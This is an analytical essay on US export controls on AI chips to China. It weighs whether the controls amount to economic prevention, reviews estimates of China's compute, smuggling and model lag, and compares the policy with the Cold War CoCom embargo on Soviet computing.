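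Allen's analysis of the controls for CSIS supports the comparison with preventive war. He expected the government to keep the limit on chip speed fixed while the rest of the world advanced, so that China would fall further behind each year. The controls on chipmaking tools went further. They were meant to push China's chipmaking below the level it had already reached and to close the most advanced production line at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Allen called this "strangling with an intent to kill". He also thought the administration had acted because it believed China might otherwise catch up, a fear similar to that of a state that starts a preventive war.

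American officials described the purpose of the controls as military. Sullivan argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023) that they covered a narrow set of technologies that could tilt the military balance. The 2026 rule likewise cites the danger of AI helping China develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. Its exemption for recommendation systems fits this explanation, because those systems are commercially valuable but matter little in war.

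The controls can have a military purpose and still be preventive, since preventive wars are usually about military power too. Bradford and colleagues note that the newest American stealth fighter still has systems that use a twenty-year-old type of chip. Cutting China off from the latest chips therefore does little to weaken the weapons it has now. The controls mostly target what AI might let China's armed forces do later, and acting against a distant danger of this kind is prevention.

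Officials also found that they could not restrict only the Chinese military. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres bought them through shell companies. The 2022 controls also covered civilian buyers because China's government ties its technology companies to its armed forces. Whatever the motive, the controls hold back much of China's civilian AI industry.

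The rest of the trade between the US and China is better evidence against calling the chip controls economic war. Sullivan pointed out in 2023 that trade between the two countries had reached a record the year before. A country fighting an economic war would not normally go on buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its enemy's goods. Allen contrasted the chip controls with the 2022 sanctions on Russia, which were meant to cause a recession. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said the policy was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent a conflict.

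The chip sales are even harder to reconcile with the name "economic prevention". A government determined to stop a rival's rise would not license H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that the sales serve a strategic purpose, because Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to build a Chinese alternative. But the revenue share suggests that money mattered too.

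"Economic prevention" fairly describes the controls from 2022 to 2024 and the November 2026 rule. It fits the policy of 2025 and early 2026 less well, because Washington then treated access to chips partly as something to sell or trade. "War" is misleading for the whole period because it suggests either armed force or a general attack on China's economy. Chinese officials take a darker view of the controls, and their view has more influence on whether China retaliates.

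### The split in Washington

The substitution argument assumes that a government can keep its controls in place as long as the danger lasts. American policy has changed often, partly because officials, legislators and companies disagree about whether selling chips to China helps or harms the United States.

Many members of Congress want tighter controls. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that before the administration acted, the House had passed a bill by New York Republican Michael Lawler to control remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

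Chipmakers want to keep their customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024) reports that American firms make more than 80 percent of their sales overseas and spend an unusually large share of their revenue on research. Lost sales would leave them less to spend on staying ahead, so a control meant to protect the American lead could shrink it. This argument is weaker for AI chips as long as buyers elsewhere want every chip Nvidia can make, because Nvidia can sell the chips China does not get to someone else at little cost.

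The administration seems divided. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this happen before. The bureau may be distancing itself from the rule by pointing out that others wrote it. The rule came out within days of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigning over his ties to a former executive of a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. In the same week, President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping.

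The law makes chip controls easy to change. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the bureau used its powers under a 2018 act to issue the 132-page rule without asking for comments first. A president can loosen controls almost as quickly. Bradford and colleagues expect business lobbying to restrain the policy, and observe that the American government usually intervenes in the economy during an emergency and returns to free markets afterwards. If they are right, controls may weaken during a long competition without a visible crisis. A law that let Congress block licences would make sales harder to approve, but would also leave a president with less to offer China in a negotiation.

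In the numerical example, strong controls were better than war only if they lasted for more than three-quarters of the future. Limits on chip sales seem unlikely to last that long, since the H20 chip went from legal to banned to legal again within four months.

The controls on chipmaking tools look more dependable than those on chips. The decisions to sell the H20 and H200 left them in place, and they may matter more in the long run, because an AI chip is out of date within a few years while a factory can produce chips for decades. Morrison Foerster also sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, despite "fits and starts".

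Some of the reversals may not count against the substitution argument. Officials who approve chip sales probably do not see China's progress in AI as an urgent danger, so they would have little interest in a preventive attack either. But if they later changed their minds, China might already have bought enough chips, and learned enough from using them, that new controls would achieve much less. The government would then have fewer alternatives to force at the time it most feared China's progress.

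## How much have the controls slowed China, and what is a delay worth?

Controls can reduce China's computing power without slowing its models much, and its models can trail America's for other reasons, so neither China's compute nor the gap between the two countries' best models shows how much the controls have slowed China. Analysts can estimate both, but nobody can observe how far China's models would trail without the controls.

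### How much compute can China get?

Analysts often count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, counting chips it bought legally, smuggled, made itself or rented abroad. Most of that compute comes from Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the number of H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 at about 20 million, of which the main American cloud companies hold around 16 million.

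The most detailed study of smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the flow of diverted chips to China in two ways. First, it listed the chips that prosecutors or journalists say never reached their lawful destinations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of the list. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public, allowed for false allegations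 and chips that never arrived, and got 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, and got 700,000.

The weak point is the detection rate, which Epoch based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud and thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk fall within Epoch's range, but this only weakly confirms it, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method.

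Chinese factories can probably make AI processors in large numbers, but they do not have enough high-bandwidth memory for them. This limits how many Ascend AI chips Huawei can finish. If China imported as many H200s as the January 2026 rule seemed to allow, Ascends would supply only about a quarter of the compute China adds this year. The memory shortage may ease in 2027 and 2028 as the Chinese manufacturer CXMT increases production.

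Data-centre space is less of a problem for China. Published estimates of its capacity differ by a factor of 15, so Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 facilities. They found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States. Many of these facilities are used for ordinary computing, but China's share of the world's data centres is clearly larger than its share of AI chips.

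### Rented chips and the November rule

The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so forecasts rely heavily on assumptions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling about 7 percent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a forecast that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Together these figures imply that China would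 have access to almost 9 million H100-equivalents in total. The share for smuggling is much smaller than in Epoch's estimate, which left out rented chips and stopped at the end of 2025.

If the November 2026 rule ended all large-scale renting, China would lose nearly a third of that compute. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because officials can still grant licences and small customers fall below the rule's limit. Some companies may also turn to smugglers. After the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, more than $1 billion worth of other AI chips reached China illegally within about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch cites.

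There are early signs that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, though other factors may have contributed.

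Congress could give the policy a firmer legal basis. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* examines a bill that would give the Bureau of Industry and Security direct authority over rented compute, which the November rule regulates only through the supply of chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch measures how long ago the best American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months, with a low of four. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

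Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American ones are closed. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The Western experts whom Volz and Metz cited later that year put the American lead at around six months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the lead could grow to nine months because of the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

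The estimates differ partly because analysts measure the gap in different ways. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an American one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it, or draw smooth lines through both countries' releases. The choice can change the answer by months. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on Epoch's index, and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points take almost seven months, not four.

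The gap looks much smaller in percentages. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

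A gap of a few percent can still represent months of work. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.5 scores roughly 8 points higher, an improvement of only about 5 percent. Bloomberg's figures are good evidence that China was catching up in the first half of 2026, but they do not show how long it would take to close the gap.

### What if there had been no controls?

The gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 14 months to well under a year while the United States was tightening its chip controls. The controls may still have slowed China, because Chinese developers had started late and might have caught up faster with better chips.

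A lack of money also holds Chinese laboratories back. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed their shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025. America's four biggest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Without controls, those two could have bought better chips, but they still could not have matched Anthropic's budget.

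The controls reduce how much computing power Chinese buyers get for their money. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and companies that mix Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones have to deal with incompatible software.

Chinese companies' own plans are more direct evidence of what the controls do. People familiar with the developer Moonshot told Reuters that it expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute, The Business Times reported. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new compute rule could push the release into 2027. The sources are anonymous, and companies that are behind schedule have a reason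 to blame the US government.

How much a longer gap between releases adds to the lag depends on how much each new model improves. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, but made each one twice as big an improvement, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so it would fall only three months further behind. But if each model improved no more than before, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall another six months behind every year.

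Unless China would otherwise have taken the lead, the controls have so far delayed it by no more than the gap between the two countries' models, which is a matter of months. Money and distillation safeguards probably explain some of that gap. The controls may have a larger effect in future if the November rule holds and AI keeps needing more compute.

### Do controls backfire?

Critics argue that the controls speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back, because Nvidia's lost customers turn to Huawei and developers who are short of compute learn to use it more efficiently. American companies also lose sales.

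The lost sales are large. China imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. They provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so China paid roughly $82,000 for each. The chips in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and would have been far cheaper than the H20s even at double that. By this measure, Nvidia earned a lot from the H20 while China gained little computing power, but the measure understates the chip's value because it leaves out its fast memory.

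There is also evidence for the efficiency argument. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. Bloomberg Intelligence sees Chinese companies taking a leaner approach than American ones. But American companies can also use any methods the Chinese publish, and can take them further because they have more compute. Efficiency therefore helps China manage with fewer chips, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap.

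Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency. China set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, before the controls of October 2022. Its treatment of the H20 chip is stronger evidence. After Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, which suggests that it valued self-sufficiency more than access to American chips.

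That reply answers only part of the criticism. Beijing may have wanted Chinese chips all along, but Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's, as the $18 billion shows. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch and may also have led Beijing to push harder. Rhodium Group described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side even as China sped up its efforts to replace American technology.

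The outcome of that wager depends largely on the controls on memory and chipmaking tools. A ban on Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's, but Huawei cannot meet it without enough memory and good factories. Controls are most likely to backfire if the United States blocks finished chips while China gets the tools to make its own. The Soviet Union also had to build computers that the West would not sell it, and its experience shows how such a policy can turn out over a much longer period.

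### How much does a lag of a few months matter?

How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours.

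If China follows the same path some months later, the ratio between the two countries' task lengths is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. A seven-month lag is 7 ÷ 3.6 = 1.94 doublings, which makes a factor of about 3.8. The table gives the factor for other lags and other speeds:

| China's lag | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
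|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models, early 2026) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 months (Western experts, late 2026) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 7 months (average, 2023 to 2025) | 1.2 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 9 months (possible future gap) | 1.3 | 5.7 | 32 |

With the current gap of around six months, American models would handle 27-hour tasks when Chinese models could handle tasks of about eight and a half hours. The controls caused only part of that difference. If they caused three of the six months, they account for a 1.8-fold difference in task length.

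A six-month lag hardly matters if progress slows until a doubling takes two years. If progress stops altogether, China catches up six months later, and America keeps only what it gained while it was ahead.

If AI speeds up its own development, the same lag matters much more. Suppose better models help researchers cut the doubling time to 1.8 months and then to 0.9. A six-month lag would then be worth a factor of 10, and later about 100. Chinese developers would get the same help from their own models, but six months later and with fewer chips for experiments. This is the case in which a small lead might become a decisive advantage and a laggard would have most reason to fear waiting.

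These factors do not measure national power. As Stokes argued of AGI, the owner still has to find valuable tasks for the technology.

### What can a delay buy?

A short delay may be worth little in itself, as the running example shows. Suppose the future's total worth of 10 is spread evenly over ten years, so that each year is worth 1, and the leader's strength is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Postponing the fall by six months is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The controls reduce the leader's payoff by 0.5, so the delay alone would have to last 20 months to offset that loss.

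The result changes if the leader uses the six months to harden its computer networks and adopt AI more widely, so that its strength falls only to 0.4. It then gets 0.3 for the first half-year and 3.8 for the rest, or 4.1 in all, compared with 3 if it waits without controls. The gain of 1.1 exceeds the cost of the controls, and nearly all of it comes from the preparations.

Some preparations fit into a few months better than others. Developers can test a model for dangerous behaviour in that time, and software companies can repair flaws before a rival gets an AI system that is equally good at finding them. Armed forces usually need years to buy new equipment and retrain people, so a short lead helps them only if they have already begun. Diplomats can bargain with the controls, as Washington did when it suspended its expanded blacklist in return for Chinese rare earths, but a control no longer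 delays China once it has been traded away.

American companies have so far used most of their lead to build stronger models. Some people in the industry want to use it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No law requires this yet. A lead of four months could cover one 90-day wait, but several waits in a row would use it up if China kept up its pace.

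China might not keep its pace if America slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue for asking instead how far behind China would be in that case. They separate what China can do with its own chips, data and researchers from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. Slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. If they could move at only half their usual speed on their own, a six-month lead would last a year.

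## Did denying computers to the Soviet Union work?

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, including computers. Soviet planners responded by copying American machines and stealing designs and tools they could not buy. Soviet computing stayed years behind, but the embargo probably explains only part of that lag, because the Soviet economy was also bad at making and using computers.

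### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their rules through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It started work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members and eventually had 17, including Japan and most of NATO. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement. Members had signed no treaty, and the committee could not punish a country that broke the rules. At first, American aid kept members cooperating. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

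CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. The industrial list had three levels:

- goods that members could not sell to the bloc without special permission;
- goods that they could sell up to a fixed quantity;
- goods that they could sell if they monitored how the buyer used them.

A government had to request an exception to sell an embargoed item. Representatives considered these requests every week, and any member could block a sale because decisions had to be unanimous. Even so, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had the strictest export rules of any member but received about half the exceptions, probably because American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers of computers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025)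 reports that in one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

Washington also made concessions to keep its allies in the system. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, it let Britain sell its slower computers to the East but strictly controlled sales of faster ones.

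### Copying the IBM System/360

In the mid-1960s, Soviet factories made many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs. In 1964 IBM had announced the System/360, a family of large and small machines that all ran the same software. Soviet officials wanted a similar family. In January 1967 a commission recommended copying IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on. *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* (computer-museum.ru), by a former chief designer of the series, explains that the main attraction was IBM's large stock of software.

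Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer, tried to change the plan in 1969. He preferred the designs of the British company ICL and the West German company Siemens, whose computers were easier to obtain and whose engineers were willing to help. His opponents replied that work on the IBM design was well advanced and that they could get IBM's software despite the embargo. They won in December 1969, and Rameev left the project. The Soviet Union developed the new family of computers, called the ES EVM or Ryad, with five East European countries.

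Soviet engineers knew from IBM's architecture what their computers had to do, but they still had to make the parts. These included integrated circuits, magnetic discs and multilayer circuit boards, none of which Soviet industry could yet mass-produce. The engineers also had to write new microprograms, the low-level code that makes the circuits carry out each instruction, because IBM's code did not suit the speed of Soviet circuits.

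Copying took a lot of work. East German engineers took an IBM machine apart and measured its components, and they needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach a production prototype, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) adds that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. IBM's technical documents, many of them public, helped more than the IBM machines the Soviets had obtained.

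Copying IBM's architecture mainly reduced risk, because Soviet designers knew that it worked and that customers could use it for many purposes. They had more trouble where they made their own design choices. One large model, the ES-1050, had circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for similar components. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising such boards but missed that enthusiasm for them later faded.

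The bloc made about 1,700 of the new computers from 1971 to 1975, far fewer than the 12,000 to 15,000 a senior planner had hinted at. Their memories were about a quarter of the planned size. At the official exchange rate, one mid-sized model cost $1.24 million, while its nearest IBM equivalent cost about $250,000, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) judged the machines backward by Western standards but of considerable technological and economic importance.

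The need for compatibility then kept Soviet computers behind IBM's. New Soviet machines had to run IBM's newer software as well as programs written for their predecessors, so designers couldn't start copying a computer until IBM released it. Soviet factories began series production of the two smallest System/360 copies in late 1972 and reached a large scale only in 1974. IBM had released the System/360's successor, the System/370, by 1971. The bloc completed its first prototypes of a System/370 copy in 1976 and was still setting up production in 1980.

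In 1977 the CIA put Soviet computer technology roughly ten years behind the West. In a 1980 report, it estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, but it expected the gap to grow. It predicted that by the late 1980s the Soviet Union would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years.

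Independent Soviet designs might not have done better than copies of IBM's machines. In 1969 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who had led the commission that chose IBM's architecture, told officials that the Soviet stock of software was at about the American level of 1960. This lag of about nine years existed before the country had built any of the copies.

### What the KGB collected

Western governments knew that the Soviet Union was stealing technology but not how much. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, and code-named him Farewell. He photographed 4,000 documents about the KGB's collection of Western science and technology, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996). President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan about Vetrov that summer.

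The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the system worked. Weapons designers asked for particular foreign products or documents. A commission of defence-industry ministers approved the requests, set a budget for each and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. One order from the mid-1970s was for the KGB to get documents on three models of the IBM System/370.

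By the early 1980s, the commission was issuing more than 3,500 orders a year, and collectors filled about a third of them. They brought back 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents annually. Military researchers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. A separate program bought factory equipment in quantity, often through false buyers. In about ten years, it obtained more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics.

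Using the Farewell documents, the US Defense Department calculated that these efforts had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress the damage. Its estimate and the CIA's forecast of a growing lag in computers could both be right, because a country can make good circuits for a few weapons long before it can make thousands of reliable office computers. The Soviet armed forces had first choice of circuits, and civilian computer makers got what was left.

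Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* reports that a French official who had studied Vetrov's papers complained that Soviet spies were getting their information largely from open sources. But the Defense Department's paper estimated that Western governments had classified or restricted about three-quarters of the documents and equipment that mattered most to Soviet military research.

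Western companies also sold goods that CoCom had banned. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines, which cut metal very precisely. A Leningrad shipyard used the technology to make quieter submarine propellers, and American analysts discovered the new designs in 1987. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines in breach of the rules. Officials in Paris defended the French sale partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

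### Three lessons for the chip controls

Lind and Mastanduno, writing in the Texas National Security Review, draw three lessons from CoCom:

- Controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect.
- CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Today's controls also leak, and China is better at using what it gets.
- CoCom caused serious quarrels among allies even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are now, so such quarrels are likely to return.

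They attribute the growth of controls to politics. Civilian technology strengthens armies, foreign crises lead to calls for punishment, and politicians attack each other for being too soft. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, for example, American politicians were outraged that the invading forces were using trucks from a factory with Western equipment.

The size of CoCom's embargo list suggests that controls expanded when Cold War tension rose and shrank when it eased. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives one estimate that the list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at around 150 from the mid-1960s to 1976.

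However, even if nothing is added to a control list, a fixed speed limit will eventually cover ordinary computers as they get faster. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. US controls on AI chips could likewise come to cover consumer chips if the performance limits stay the same while those chips improve.

The history of the chip controls is similarly mixed. The United States expanded them in 2023, 2024 and November 2026, but it also approved sales of the H20 and H200 and dropped the diffusion rule. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought every day to stop the controls from spreading. Expanding controls does not always weaken enforcement, though. Several of the new chip rules made the original controls more effective by closing gaps, such as sales to Chinese-owned data centres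 abroad.

The evidence that export controls leak is strong for both the Soviet Union and China. Soviet agents and traders obtained much of what CoCom banned, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. But one stolen design can serve every factory in a country and one milling machine can shape many propellers, while a smuggled AI chip adds only its own computing power, and developers need thousands. China therefore has to keep smuggling or renting chips, which gives the United States more chances to interfere.

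China makes better use of foreign technology than the Soviet Union did. Lind and Mastanduno describe a Soviet chemical plant whose managers made a British supplier rewrite the instruction to open a valve. The new version told workers to turn the valve three times counterclockwise with both hands. China, by contrast, drew on Australian research and Californian investment to build a solar industry that now supplies 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older foreign lithography machines to make chips that the controls were meant to stop it from making, though a smaller share of its chips worked than of TSMC's.

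The worst quarrel among allies came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to honour their contracts anyway. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country had been wounded by a friend. American policymakers often acted outside the allied consensus, according to the National Academies. Of CoCom's 17 members, only the United States tried to control what foreign buyers did with its goods after export, as ChinaTalk notes in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

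Allied governments have more trade to lose today than they did during the Cold War. At most a tenth of CoCom members' trade was with the Soviet bloc, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands agreed to limit sales of chipmaking equipment only "under significant duress", another former American official said. CoCom met regularly and applied its decisions to every member at once. The United States now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies have used the resulting delays to stockpile equipment.

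But only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which gives today's controls an advantage that CoCom often lacked. Toshiba sold its machines because a competitor was already selling similar ones, and ASML has no such reason to break the rules. Defection is a greater danger with older machines and with parts, which several countries supply.

### Embargo or central planning?

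The Soviet Union's use of software is the clearest evidence against giving the embargo most of the credit. Soviet organisations had little trouble getting Western application programs, which do particular jobs such as airline reservations, but the CIA found in 1980 that they were slow to use these programs well and that Soviet suppliers gave users poor instructions and maintenance. Soviet offices ran their computers for 11 to 12 hours a day, when 16 to 18 was the minimum for economic use in the West. They also needed two and a half to three times as many people to operate them as Western offices did.

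Central planning explains much of this. A factory manager's main task was to meet a production quota, and new equipment disrupted production. Managers who refused it had no competitors to fear. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying added to the problem, because Western technology had advanced by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a plant.

The embargo probably did more harm to hardware. Shortages of integrated circuits held back production of the new computers until about 1974, and CoCom restricted exports of the machines used to make these circuits. After the Soviet Union illegally obtained equipment for making and testing computer memory, it could give its later models more memory. This is good evidence that a lack of foreign tools had held Soviet producers back.

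East Germany faced the same CoCom rules as its allies, yet it produced the most reliable computer in the family, which could run an unmodified IBM operating system. This suggests that better engineering could overcome much of the embargo. However, the CIA also attributed East Germany's success to its close contacts with West German manufacturers, so the embargo may have hurt it less in practice.

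Experts at the time gave the controls some credit. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson, a more independent observer, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. No one has reliably determined how much of the Soviet lag came from the controls and how much from the inflexible Soviet economy. Each also made the other's effects worse, because a more flexible economy could have replaced the missing tools sooner.

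Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because of its own economy, and they expect controls to work less well against China. China's greater skill makes it more likely to develop substitutes in the long run. But if Soviet factories would have lagged anyway, the Soviet case is weak evidence of what an embargo can do to a capable industry. Chinese companies could quickly put good foreign tools to use, so each year without them may set China back more than it did the Soviet Union.

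### What the absence of war can prove

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other during the 44 years of CoCom. This counts against the idea that restricting a rival's technology must lead to war. It is much weaker evidence that the restrictions prevented a war, because both countries had nuclear weapons, which could also explain why they didn't fight.

In the running example, the leader attacks only if the harm it would suffer from war is less than 3, and a nuclear war would harm it far more than that. The leader therefore waits whether or not it has export controls. The target would not attack to escape the controls either, unless they harmed it almost as much as a nuclear war would.

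The early 1950s are a slightly better test. CoCom's list was longest in 1952, only three years after the first Soviet atomic test, and nuclear deterrence was weaker then than it later became. The superpowers still did not fight each other directly. But the Soviet Union traded little with the West, so even strict controls took away little that it depended on. It therefore had less reason to fight over them than Japan had after losing its oil in 1941.

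Nuclear deterrence should restrain the United States and China as it restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, for as long as both trust their arsenals. The Soviet Union could fall ten years behind in computers and still threaten American cities. If Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI would cost them that ability, the Cold War would be a poor guide to what they might do.

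## Can a lagging state keep up by copying?

Soviet engineers needed years to copy a computer after IBM released it. Chinese AI companies have usually matched American models within months, with far fewer chips. If China can count on doing so again, it has less to fear from an American lead and less reason to attack.

### How fast following works

AI research is expensive partly because most ideas fail, and a fast follower lets its rival bear the expense of those failures. It can learn what worked from published papers, models anyone can download, people it hires, and the mere news that somebody has succeeded.

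Knowing that a method works can help a lagging developer even when the details are secret. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning and published few details of its training. But other developers now knew that a model could get much better at mathematics and programming by working through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published a paper on how the model was trained.

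Researchers who change employers also know which experiments failed, and companies seldom publish those results. In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind to lead basic research in its AI division.

Open-weight models save a follower even more work, because it can adapt a finished model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, this kind of copying now helps Americans at least as much as it helps China. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese models.

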